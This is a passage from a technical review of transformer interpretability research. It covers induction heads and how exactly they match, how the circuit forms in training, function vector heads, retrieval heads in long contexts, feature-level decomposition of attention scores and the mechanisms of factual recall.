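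Later work supports the more modest claim that a model with MLPs can need its induction heads without those heads being the whole mechanism. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examines. The best head in each model put 87% to 98% of its attention on the right token, compared with about 1% for a random head. In the smallest model, zeroing the best head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while zeroing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. This doesn't show that the MLP does the copying, because removing a whole MLP disrupts the network far more than removing one head. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), likewise describes the two-head circuit as sufficient in a two-layer model and the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

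### How exact is the match?

Olsson and colleagues published several replications alongside their paper. In one, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and his coworkers tested directly whether the match is exact. They trained two-layer models without MLPs and found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. They then replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the head's contribution remained. On their scale, 0% means the model does as badly as it would without the head, and 100% means it does as well as the original.

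| Idealised attention | Share of the loss difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head attends only to the previous token | 99% |
| Induction head attends only to the first token and to exact matches, A B … A | about 65% |
| The same, with longer matches, A B C … A B, included | about 75% |

The previous-token head therefore does almost exactly what its name suggests, but the induction head is not purely an exact-match lookup. Even with the longer matches, an exact-match rule leaves about a quarter of the induction head's usefulness unexplained.

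Scherlis also looked at the weights and found that K-composition with the previous-token head dominated the induction head's QK circuit, as in the standard account. The OV circuit copied tokens, but with some blurring between tokens of similar meaning. That blurring affects what the head copies, not where it attends, so it cannot explain the missing quarter. Some of the shortfall might come from errors in how a simple rule divides attention between the first token and the matches, or among several matches, rather than from loose matching.

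A follow-up from Redwood, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, investigated which inputs the induction heads need. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by replacing everything it treats as irrelevant with activations from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should do as well as before. The study tested a two-layer model with eight heads per layer on tokens where induction is especially helpful. Feeding the induction heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The table shows how much of this difference each hypothesis recovered when applied to the queries, keys or values alone, and to all three together.

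| What the induction heads are assumed to use | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account: current token for queries and values, previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token, treated as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

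The standard account does surprisingly badly, but mostly for reasons that are compatible with exact matching. Several first-layer heads attend to all copies of the current token. These copies have the same embedding, so each head's output is the same as if it had attended to the current token alone. The induction heads use this second encoding of the token in their queries, but the standard account leaves it out. Much of the improvement down the table comes from finding other routes by which the identity of a token or its neighbours reaches the induction head.

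The 35% is compatible with Scherlis's 65% because he fixed the attention pattern without examining how the head computed it, whereas causal scrubbing cuts off inputs. Cutting off inputs also does not show that the match is exact, even at 86%, because a head that uses only the last three tokens could still give high scores to similar tokens.

### Partial matches

Partial matches are another likely part of the missing quarter. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied models on random sequences in which the next token depends on the last k tokens. They proved that a two-layer circuit can compare the last k tokens with every earlier stretch of k tokens, and give each stretch a weight proportional to

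e^(β × number of matching tokens)

Each token either matches or does not, but a stretch with only some matching tokens still gets some weight, and β determines how much. Suppose k is 2 and a text has 50 earlier stretches, of which 2 match on both tokens, 16 match on one and 32 match on neither. With β = 2, full matches get 42% of the attention and partial matches get 46%. With β = 5, full matches get 95%. As β grows, the weighting approaches the exact-match rule.

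Partial matching is often better than exact matching because, when a particular pair of tokens has occurred only once or twice, what followed it is weak evidence about what will follow next time. Similar contexts can add to that evidence. Older language models that counted word sequences used the same idea, called smoothing.

Attention to the first token can serve the same purpose. Suppose a context has occurred twice, both times followed by "red", and there are five possible tokens. A strict lookup would give "red" a probability of 100%. If the head puts 5/7 of its attention on a start token whose value is spread evenly over the vocabulary, "red" gets 43% and the other four tokens get 14% each. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary observation of every token. Here the attention sink makes the prediction less confident when there is less evidence, so it is not a sign that the lookup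 has failed.

D'Angelo and colleagues found both strategies in trained models, including standard transformers with MLPs. When different contexts had unrelated continuations and the text had a start token, the trained heads attended only to exact matches and the start token. When contexts with the same last token tended to have similar continuations, the heads also attended to partial matches, with more weight on those that shared the most recent token. How exact the match is therefore depends on the training data. These experiments used a vocabulary of five arbitrary symbols, so they could not test whether heads also match on meaning.

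In a larger model, the choice among earlier occurrences seems to depend on more than matching tokens. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examines 16 heads that copy what followed the current token at a distant earlier occurrence. Simple rules for choosing the occurrence, such as taking the one with the longest run of matching tokens before it, gave only 53% to 60% of the heads' improvement in prediction. In about a tenth of cases, the heads copied correctly from an occurrence of the current token that usually shared no preceding token with the current position and usually was not the most recent. How the heads chose among equally good matches is less clear.

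Ji-An and colleagues found that induction heads in GPT-2 Small gave their highest attention scores to the token after the match, but also raised the scores of neighbouring tokens, more so for those that came later. They compare this to human memory, in which people who recall one word from a list tend to recall nearby words next, especially those that followed it. These are scores before the softmax, though, and in the clearest head most of the final weight still fell on the correct token.

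### How the circuit forms in training

Neither half of the circuit is useful for induction without the other, so it is puzzling that training finds the circuit at all. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues solved a simplified version of this problem in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). Their model has two layers with one attention head each and no MLPs. It reads N item-label pairs, followed by one of the items again, and has to output that item's label.

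The weight matrices of this model contain 28D² numbers, where D is the length of an item's vector. Muşat and colleagues proved that training changes the weights along only 19 directions, whatever the size of D. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that no direction in the data is special. In their experiments only three of the 19 grew large, and these were the three steps of the circuit:

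1. The first layer attends from each label to the item before it.
2. The second layer attends from the final item to the label that carries a copy of that item.
3. The output layer produces the retrieved label.

Training only these three weights gave almost the same learning curve.

The steps form in reverse order. At first, attention is uniform, so the second layer returns an average of everything in the context. This average contains a little of the correct label, so the model can reduce its loss slightly by learning step 3. Training then pushes the second layer to attend to the correct label. It can find the label because the untrained first layer also computes averages, and an item makes up a larger share of the average at its own label than at any later label. This signal is faint but enough to start step 2. Once steps 2 and 3 are in place, training strongly favors step 1, which then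 forms quickly.

Both the signal and the initial benefit of following it shrink in proportion to 1/N, so the pressure to learn step 2 shrinks as 1/N². The time until the whole circuit exists therefore grows as N², so doubling the number of pairs makes it take about four times as long. This result needs stronger assumptions than the first, including that all the vectors are at right angles to each other and that the final item always comes from the last pair. It could explain why real models make little progress for a long time and then suddenly improve, but real text and real models are much less tidy.

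*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which the two kinds of head seem to appear together. At training step 120, no head scored noticeably for either role. By step 200, the loss had dropped, and the first layer contained previous-token heads and the second contained induction heads. This is compatible with the second layer developing first, because the first layer should follow soon after.

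### Chains of lookups

Some questions require several lookups in a row. Given "a = 3, b = a, c = b", finding the value of c means retrieving b, then a, then 3. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) proved that a chain of D steps needs at least log₃(2D) layers. This lower bound grows much more slowly than the number of steps. It is three layers for 13 steps and four for 40.

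In this argument, the chain is a line of 2D + 1 pieces of information, and each pair of neighbouring pieces occurs together at some position in the text. Each position starts with two neighbouring pieces. It can attend only to a position with which it already shares a piece, and it then receives everything stored there. The stretch of the line stored at a position can grow on each side by at most the length its neighbours' stretches have already reached. After t layers, no stretch is longer than 3^t + 1 pieces, and the final position needs all 2D + 1 to connect the question to the answer. Working in parallel saves layers because positions in the middle of the chain can combine their stretches before the final position reaches them.

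Real transformers will usually need more layers than the bound gives, because it ignores the causal mask and assumes that heads can copy everything without loss. It also ignores that the final position is at one end of the line and can extend its stretch in only one direction. For a single step, the bound gives a minimum of one layer, but an induction head needs two.

Muşat also trained transformers on such chains. They succeeded only when he required them to output every intermediate token. Without this requirement, models with one to eight layers all failed on chains of three steps. In a 24-layer model that succeeded, an induction head formed abruptly after 450 passes through the data. More heads then formed in the layers above it, each using the result of the previous lookup to make the next one. Three smaller models learned quite different circuits, but each began with a head that linked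 the two tokens of a pair, as the previous-token head does in induction. Existing large language models, required to answer immediately, solved chains of up to five equations almost perfectly. They can apparently perform several lookups before producing any text, but these tests did not identify the heads involved.

### Induction heads and function vector heads

People often use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives a few examples of a task and the model has to complete the next one. After "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", the answer is "slow", which an induction head cannot copy because it isn't in the prompt.

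Other researchers had found heads that seem better suited to such tasks. The outputs of these heads carry a function vector, which represents the task, such as "give the opposite". Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without any useful examples. To find these heads, researchers give the model a prompt with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer define a task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on unshuffled examples and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

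Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by each score. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. They were still related, since the heads in each group typically scored higher on the other group's measure than 90% to 95% of all heads.

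This correlation had probably misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. But in models with over a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage. Function vector heads therefore matter more for few-shot learning, and the difference grows with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

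Olsson and colleagues measured something else, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, so this doesn't refute their findings. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap between the two kinds of head narrowed as models grew. Copying helps to predict names and phrases that recur in a long document, but it helps much less with identifying a task from examples.

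Induction may still help models learn function vectors. In saved training checkpoints of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads began as induction heads, and their induction scores gradually fell. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that training later replaces with a better one in some heads. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation because heads with high function vector scores and low induction scores matter a great deal on their own. Researchers could settle whether induction is needed by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function vector heads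 still appear.

### Removing induction heads in larger models

In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested whether induction heads cause copying in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt repeated one random token several times, with different random tokens in between, and ended with the repeated token. They measured the probability that the model gave to each token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the repeated token. They call the tendency to predict these tokens serial recall. They averaged the results over 5,000 prompts to remove any effect of the particular tokens.

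All the models gave these successors higher probabilities than the other tokens in between. The researchers then ablated the 1, 10, 50 or 100 heads with the highest induction scores in each of four transformers, and compared this with ablating random heads. Ablating the induction heads reduced serial recall more in 13 of 16 comparisons, and the three exceptions were small. Even the largest effect was small: in Llama 3.1 8B, ablating 100 induction heads lowered the average probability of a successor by about 0.02 percentage points, perhaps a fifth of its original value of about 0.1%. Ablating only the highest-scoring head made hardly any difference in most models.

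Redundancy is one likely reason, since removing one induction head from an ordinary model leaves a dozen or so others. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models on random sequences of 128 tokens. Models with a built-in copying component had only four and usually concentrated their induction in a single sharp head, yet they copied better.

Serial recall also depended on where a match was. Mistral gave more probability to successors near the end of the prompt, and other models had different preferences, so the lookup used more than the token's identity. In a second experiment, Bajaj and colleagues hid five three-token sequences in a long prompt. The sequences shared a middle token but had unique first and last tokens. When the prompt ended with the first two tokens of one sequence, the transformers usually gave its third token the highest probability,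 so they were using more than the last token of the prompt to find the match. The third tokens of the other sequences often got some extra probability too, as partial matching would predict. Ablating induction heads frequently made this interference worse.

However, serial recall alone does not show that a model uses attention. Mamba, a state-space model, has no attention heads and compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size state, but it also favoured the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

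## Must the query and the key share the same words?

Most of the tests of induction heads used repeated tokens, which a head can match by identity alone. A question about a long document may repeat the wording of the passage that answers it, or share only its meaning. A head that matches only tokens should find the passage only if the question repeats its wording.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that find information in long texts. Their test, a standard one called needle in a haystack, hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. One hidden sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to have a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

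While the model writes its answer, a head earns credit for a token if it meets two conditions:

- The position with the head's largest weight lies in the hidden sentence.
- The token at that position is the token that the model is writing.

A head's retrieval score is the fraction of tokens in the hidden sentence for which it earns credit. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

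In models from four families, only 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold. Fewer than 1% scored above 0.5, and between 45% and 73% scored zero. Further training on longer texts or on chat barely changed which heads scored highly.

The researchers then masked some of the heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B. Accuracy was 63.6% with the 20 highest-scoring heads masked and 94.7% with 20 random heads masked. Some of the wrong answers were incomplete, such as one that mentioned the sandwich but not the park. In others, the retrieval heads attended mainly to the first tokens of the text, the usual attention sink, and the model invented an answer such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Outside this artificial test, on questions about recent news articles, masking 100 retrieval heads lowered a Mistral model's score by 23 points more than masking 100 random ones.

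These results show that a few heads do much of the copying from long texts, but not how those heads find the right place. The retrieval score depends on what the head attends to and what the model writes, not on how the query matches the key. The question about San Francisco also repeats most of the first half of the hidden sentence, so a head could find the sentence by matching either words or meaning. A head also gets the same score whether its largest attention weight is 3% or 99%.

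### Retrieval by matching tokens

In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the match between queries and keys while building a search index from a model's own attention heads. Their system processes a document before any question is asked and stores the keys of 16 heads. When a question arrives, the system computes the heads' queries from the question alone and compares them with the stored keys. The researchers chose the heads that put the most attention on the answers to 80 test questions.

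In documents of 128,000 tokens, the 16 heads of Llama 3.1 8B selected 2,048 tokens that included the answer for 80.9% of questions. The figure was 69.3% for BM25, a standard search method that scores passages by the words they share with the question.

To find out what the heads match on, Ma and colleagues first gave the model 200 random tokens twice in a row and measured how much attention each head paid to the token that an induction head would copy. The 16 heads averaged 0.195, and Llama's other heads averaged 0.023. The researchers then took real questions and, for each content word that also occurred in the document, measured how much of its attention went to the matches or to the tokens right after them.

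| Model | Where the heads attend | The 16 heads | All other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right after the match | 8.99% | 0.38% |
| Mistral 7B | Right after the match | 3.78% | 0.19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | The match itself | 7.01% | 0.31% |

The heads in Llama and Mistral therefore behave like induction heads. The Qwen2.5 heads find the same word but attend to that word itself. Copying a word from the question would not answer the question, so the Qwen2.5 heads presumably pass on other information from the residual stream at that position, or help later heads find the right passage.

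Models also depend on these heads when they read a document in the normal way. On a set of retrieval tasks with 32,000-token texts, masking the 16 heads lowered Llama's score from 82.5 to 54.4, while masking 23 random sets of 16 heads from the same layers left a median score of 79.3. But three of those random sets lowered the score at least as much as the selected heads did. The five most harmful sets all contained one of two heads in layer 8, and masking just one of these two heads lowered the score by 17 points. The selection method had missed both, so it does not find every head that matters for retrieval.

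### How sharp is a weight of 9%?

Llama's 9% is about 180 times what uniform attention would give, though it looks low for a lookup. The positions right after a match make up only 0.05% of the text, or about 16 positions in a text of 32,000 tokens, so each gets a little over half a percent on average. If we assume that the 16 positions have the same score and all other tokens share a lower one, the gap between the two scores is about 5.3. Putting 90% of the weight on the 16 positions would require a gap of 9.8.

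The average could come from heads that always put 9% of their attention on the matches, or from heads that put 90% there for one word in ten and almost none otherwise. A useful head might well ignore most occurrences of an ordinary question word such as "city", which may appear in many irrelevant places. Ma and colleagues removed position information from the queries and keys, which could make the heads more or less sharp than usual. Attention sinks cannot account for the remaining 91%, because the researchers left the sink tokens out of the softmax.

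So the measurement is good evidence of token matching but does not show that the heads return a single value. The search system doesn't need them to, because it adds up the weights from all the words in the question and all 16 heads, and a passage can be selected by receiving a little weight from each. The exponential in the softmax still matters a great deal. Ranking positions in 32,000-token texts by the heads' raw scores instead of their softmax weights reduced the share of questions for which the selection contained the answer from 80% to 43%. Without the exponential, a few very high scores no longer stand out enough from thousands of middling ones.

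Keeping only the sharpest heads tests more directly whether retrieval depends on sharp attention. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, did this in three hybrid models, which combine attention layers with state-space layers like Mamba's. They computed the entropy of each head's attention weights, kept the heads with the lowest entropy, and set the output of the others to zero.

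In Jamba, the largest of the three, keeping about 15% of the heads was enough for near-perfect accuracy on a hidden-sentence test, and the score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, fell by only six points. With no attention at all, the MMLU score fell by about 42 points and all three models retrieved nothing, even when the prompt contained the text and the question twice. Retrieval in these models evidently needs attention, but not much of it. Whether it needs the sharpest heads in particular is less clear, because Michalak and Abreu varied how many heads they kept but not how they chose them. Selecting by entropy will also keep heads that put all their weight on a sink.

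A further experiment in the same study altered the attention weights directly while the smallest model, RecurrentGemma-2B, was writing its answer.

| Change to the weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3% |
| Zero weight on the hidden sentence | 3.7% |
| Zero weight on everything else | 85.7% |
| Equal weight on every token of the hidden sentence, zero elsewhere | 3.7% |

Removing the rest of the text helped considerably, which suggests that irrelevant tokens had been interfering with retrieval. But when every token in the right sentence received the same weight, the model did as badly as if it could not attend to the sentence at all. To copy a sentence, a model has to move its attention from one token to the next as it writes, and equal weights prevent this. The equal weighting applied to every head at once, though, including heads that would normally have attended elsewhere, so some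 of the damage may have a different cause.

### Evidence that shares no word with the question

Token matching fails most obviously when the answer is several steps away from the question. Suppose a long text contains the statements "A = 71", "B = A" and "C = B", far apart, and the question asks for every variable with the value 71. Only the first statement contains "71". On such a task with five statements, the heads in Ma and colleagues' study never selected the whole chain. Llama scored 35.8 on the tokens selected from texts of 128,000 tokens, and 98.8 when the researchers added the missing statements.

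This failure is compatible with exact matching, because each step of the chain could be a literal lookup. Once a model has found "A = 71", a new query for "A" would match "B = A". The search system cannot make this second query, because it computes its queries from the question alone. Llama can make the second query when it reads the full text, and it scored 96.0 on texts of 32,000 tokens and 60.8 on texts of 128,000.

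Retrieval is harder when no chain of shared words links the question to the answer. Like the usual test, the *NoLiMa* (2025) benchmark hides a sentence in a long text, but it minimizes the words that the sentence shares with the question. For example, the sentence might mention a character who lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. To connect the two, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

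Three studies from late 2026 report how open models do on this benchmark when they read the whole text. The Qwen results come from *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the Llama results from Ma and colleagues, and the NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano result from Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026), in *UNREAL*.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
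|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% | 32.9% | 17.2% | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 30.6% | 19.4% | 4.0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 31.7% | 15.5% | 1.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | – | – | – | 1.0% |

(At 128,000 tokens, the text did not quite fit into Llama's context window, and cutting it to size removed the hidden sentence in a fifth of the tests.)

On a more ordinary question-answering task, Qwen2.5 7B fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, so length alone does not explain these scores. The models tested are all fairly small, however, and larger ones may be much better at connecting an opera house with a city. Adjusting the position encoding to suit the question raised Qwen2.5 7B from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens, so part of the difficulty seems to come from how attention handles position, not only from the missing overlap.

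### Do the same heads also match on meaning?

Ma and colleagues conclude that their heads miss evidence that shares no token with the question, but their results on *NoLiMa* are more favourable than that conclusion. The table shows how often the 2,048 selected tokens included the hidden sentence. Chance is the share of the text that 2,048 tokens make up.

| Length of text | The 16 heads | BM25 | Chance, roughly |
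|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 73% | 16% | 25% |
| 32,000 tokens | 36% | 0% | 6% |
| 128,000 tokens | 8% | 1% | 2% |

The heads did far better than chance at every length, while BM25 did worse than chance because shared words led it to the wrong passages. A strict token matcher should have failed the same way. Llama's two highest-ranked heads, both in layer 2, included the sentence only 37% of the time at 8,000 tokens, so most of the ability to find it came from the other 14 heads.

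Part of this success may come from the hidden sentence standing out from the surrounding text, in which case the heads could find it whatever the question was. This happened in one of the word-matching tasks, where eight hidden sentences followed the same template. The tokens selected for one question contained the answers to the other seven just as reliably as its own. Running the same check on *NoLiMa* would show how much of the 73% depends on a link between the city and the opera house.

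Kinderman and colleagues looked for a link between question and answer in the internal vectors of Nemotron 3 Nano. They split each text into passages, averaged the keys in each passage and the queries in the question, and took the dot product of the two averages. Without any training, this ranked the right passage highly more often than chance. They then trained an add-on of fewer than 500,000 parameters to rank passages using the model's residual stream. When the model read only the top-ranked passages, its accuracy at 128,000 tokens rose from 1.0% to 24.8%. The model's vectors evidently contain some of the information needed to connect question and answer, but its ordinary attention hardly uses it when so many tokens compete.

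Other evidence comes from heads that copy meanings. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) distinguishes the usual token induction heads from concept induction heads, which copy whole words, even those made of several tokens. Concept induction heads attend to the last token of a multi-token word and are responsible for tasks like translating single words. Token induction heads are essential for copying nonsense, which has no meaning to carry over. Ablating the token induction heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

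The two kinds of head therefore work in parallel, and a model can lose either kind without losing the other. But paraphrasing and translation mainly concern the OV circuit. A head could find a word by an exact match on its neighbour and still copy the word's meaning, so these results alone do not show that the QK circuit matches on meaning.

### Breaking an attention score into features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for seeing what a QK circuit compares. The method uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions called features. Many features activate in response to something recognisable, such as first names or the colour yellow.

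Suppose the stream at the query position is the sum of features uᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the stream at the key position is the sum of features vⱼ with strengths bⱼ. If W is the matrix of the head's QK circuit, the attention score before scaling is

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀWvⱼ)

plus some terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Each term in the sum belongs to one pair of features, so sorting the terms by size reveals which pairs made the head attend to that position.

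Researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", and it continued with "Sue". Two kinds of feature pairs contributed to the attention from the final "Mary" to "Sue". One matched "Mary" in the query with "token after Mary" in the key, which is the exact match made by a standard induction head. The other matched on meaning, with the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" in both the query and the key.

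Scores add up before the softmax, so the two matches reinforce each other. Suppose the token match adds 4 to a score and the meaning match adds 3 (both numbers are invented). The text has 16 tokens, counting punctuation.

| Position | Token match | Meaning match | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sue" | 4 | 3 | 7 | 95% |
| Each "Mary" | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.7% |
| Each of the 13 others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |

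The token match alone would give "Sue" 78% of the weight. The meaning match alone would give it 27%, the same as each "Mary", because all three are parts of an aunt's name. In this example, the token match picks out the right position, and the meaning match makes the attention sharper.

The cross terms, such as "Mary" in the query with "name of an aunt or uncle" in the key, contributed little, so the head makes at least two separate comparisons. If it made only one, the matrix of feature pairs would have rank 1, and the product of the two cross terms would equal the product of the two matches (12 in the example).

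Kamath and colleagues tested the role of meaning on a similar text about an Aunt Sally. They chose the 3% to 10% of heads that contributed most to copying "Sally" and suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at that word, but only where it entered those heads' keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. The copying therefore depended on this feature, but the result does not completely separate meaning from tokens, because the feature is also the key's record that the word before "Sally" was "Aunt". This record is looser than an exact match would use. It also covers uncles, so an Uncle Bob in the same text would presumably have scored fairly well.

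Ma and colleagues applied a similar decomposition to Llama's top retrieval head. For 64% of questions, the query feature in the largest feature pair mainly represented the current word, as we would expect from a token match. But the five largest pairs together made up only about 9% of the total positive contribution. The match is therefore the sum of many small agreements between query and key features, some of which related words could easily share.

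In another of Kamath and colleagues' cases, the query and key have no word in common. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". One group of heads attends from the color back to "banana" when the two are consistent, and another group does so when they conflict. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

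The same heads also seem to check arithmetic. For "18+5=23", they compare a feature for numbers spaced five apart, active at "23", with the "5" earlier in the sum. If a 6 replaces the 5, attention shifts from the heads that respond to agreement to those that respond to conflict. A QK circuit can thus learn to give high scores to pairs that fit together, or to pairs that conflict, even if the two sides are different words with unrelated meanings.

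## Is recalling a learned fact a lookup by exact match?

All the heads described so far retrieve something that is already in the text, but a learned fact has to come from the weights. In "The capital of France is", a head can attend to "France", but copying that token would give the wrong answer. "Paris" could reach the end of the prompt in three ways:

- Lower layers have already added "Paris" to the residual stream at "France", and a head picks it out.
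- A head attends to "France", and its OV circuit turns "France" into "Paris".
- A head passes on "France", and an MLP at the final token turns it into "Paris".

There is evidence for all three, sometimes in the same model.

### The three-step account

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, gave the account that most later work starts from. They studied GPT-2 (the 48-layer version) and GPT-J (28 layers) on about 1,200 prompts per model. One prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", where "Beats Music" is the subject, "is owned by" expresses the relation, and the correct continuation, "Apple", is the attribute. They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly.

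They first used attention knockout to find out when information reaches the final token, blocking attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the relation words lowered the probability of the correct answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked later, in the middle-to-upper layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final token before information about the subject, regardless of which comes first in the prompt.

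To see what the residual stream at the subject contains by then, Geva and colleagues converted it into logits as if it came from the model's last layer, a technique called the logit lens. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each subject appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words. At the subject's last token, this share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. It was only 4% for the average of the subject's embeddings in GPT-2, so the layers in between add most of these associations.

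The early MLPs add most of the facts about the subject. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at the subject's last token reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. In a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", the causal mask hides "is owned by" from the MLPs at "Music", so they cannot select the owner and have to add many facts about the company at once.

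The last step is to extract the right fact. Geva and colleagues checked whether the attribute was the top token in what an attention layer added at the final position. It was in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, but for only 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject. The attention layers do more than pass on the subject's most prominent association, because the attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average in the stream at the subject. The MLPs at the final position produced the attribute as their top token for 31.3% of the prompts, so extraction by attention is common but not universal.

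Some of the associations also lie in the heads' own weights. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, some head's OV circuit alone mapped one of the subject's tokens to ten top-scoring outputs that included the attribute. In GPT-2, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. The percentages are only approximate because the test used plain embeddings, whereas heads normally receive streams that lower layers have already enriched.

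### What the query has to match

In a dictionary, "Beats Music" would be the key and "Apple" the value. In the three-step account, the query at "by" only needs to match something that the stream at "Music" has in common with other company names, such as the fact that the token ends a company name, so the query doesn't need to contain "Beats Music". Replacing Beats Music with another company would then leave the attention pattern nearly unchanged and alter only the value.

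In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) examined a narrow case of this kind in detail. They asked Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, which sport an athlete plays. The data covered 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with a completed example about golf.

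The six heads with the largest direct effect on the answer mostly attended from the end of the prompt to the last token of the athlete's name. Otherwise they attended to the start of the text or to a line break, which seem to be attention sinks. So these heads appear to match the end of a relevant name, whoever the athlete is. The prompts don't show how selective the match is, because a head that attended to the most recent name, relevant or not, would behave the same way.

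What such a head copies does depend on the athlete. The most important one was head 20 in layer 16 (counting layers from zero). Google DeepMind's researchers built a simple classifier entirely from the model's weights by multiplying this head's OV circuit by the part of the output matrix for "baseball", "basketball" and "football". When they replaced everything the model computes from the last token of the athlete's name in layer 16 onwards with this classifier, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. At the name itself, the same head also attended to its own position and wrote the sport into the residual stream. The next five most important heads relied heavily on that output.

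The sport was already in the stream well before layer 16. The classifier was about 90% accurate when applied to the stream after layer 6, and the model did nearly as well when it received only the name, without the rest of the prompt. The process at the name has two parts:

1. In layers 0 and 1, attention brings the parts of the name together at its last token. For names of two tokens, this is close to adding up one vector for the first name and one for the surname, in separate directions.
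2. From layer 2 onwards, the MLPs turn this combination into facts about the athlete, including the sport.

Attention contributes little to the second part. When the researchers fixed the attention layers from layer 2 onwards at their average output and used only the name as input, the classifier was still 85% accurate after layer 6. Its accuracy reached 94% when they included more layers.

In factual recall, the MLPs' task comes closest to an exact match. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies a basketball player, so the MLPs have to respond to the combination. The stored keys are in the weights, and no attention head compares one athlete with another. Larger models may spread the process out more. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for the smallest set of layers that could compute an attribute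 from an entity in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, and the sets often skipped layers.

### Where "France" becomes "Paris"

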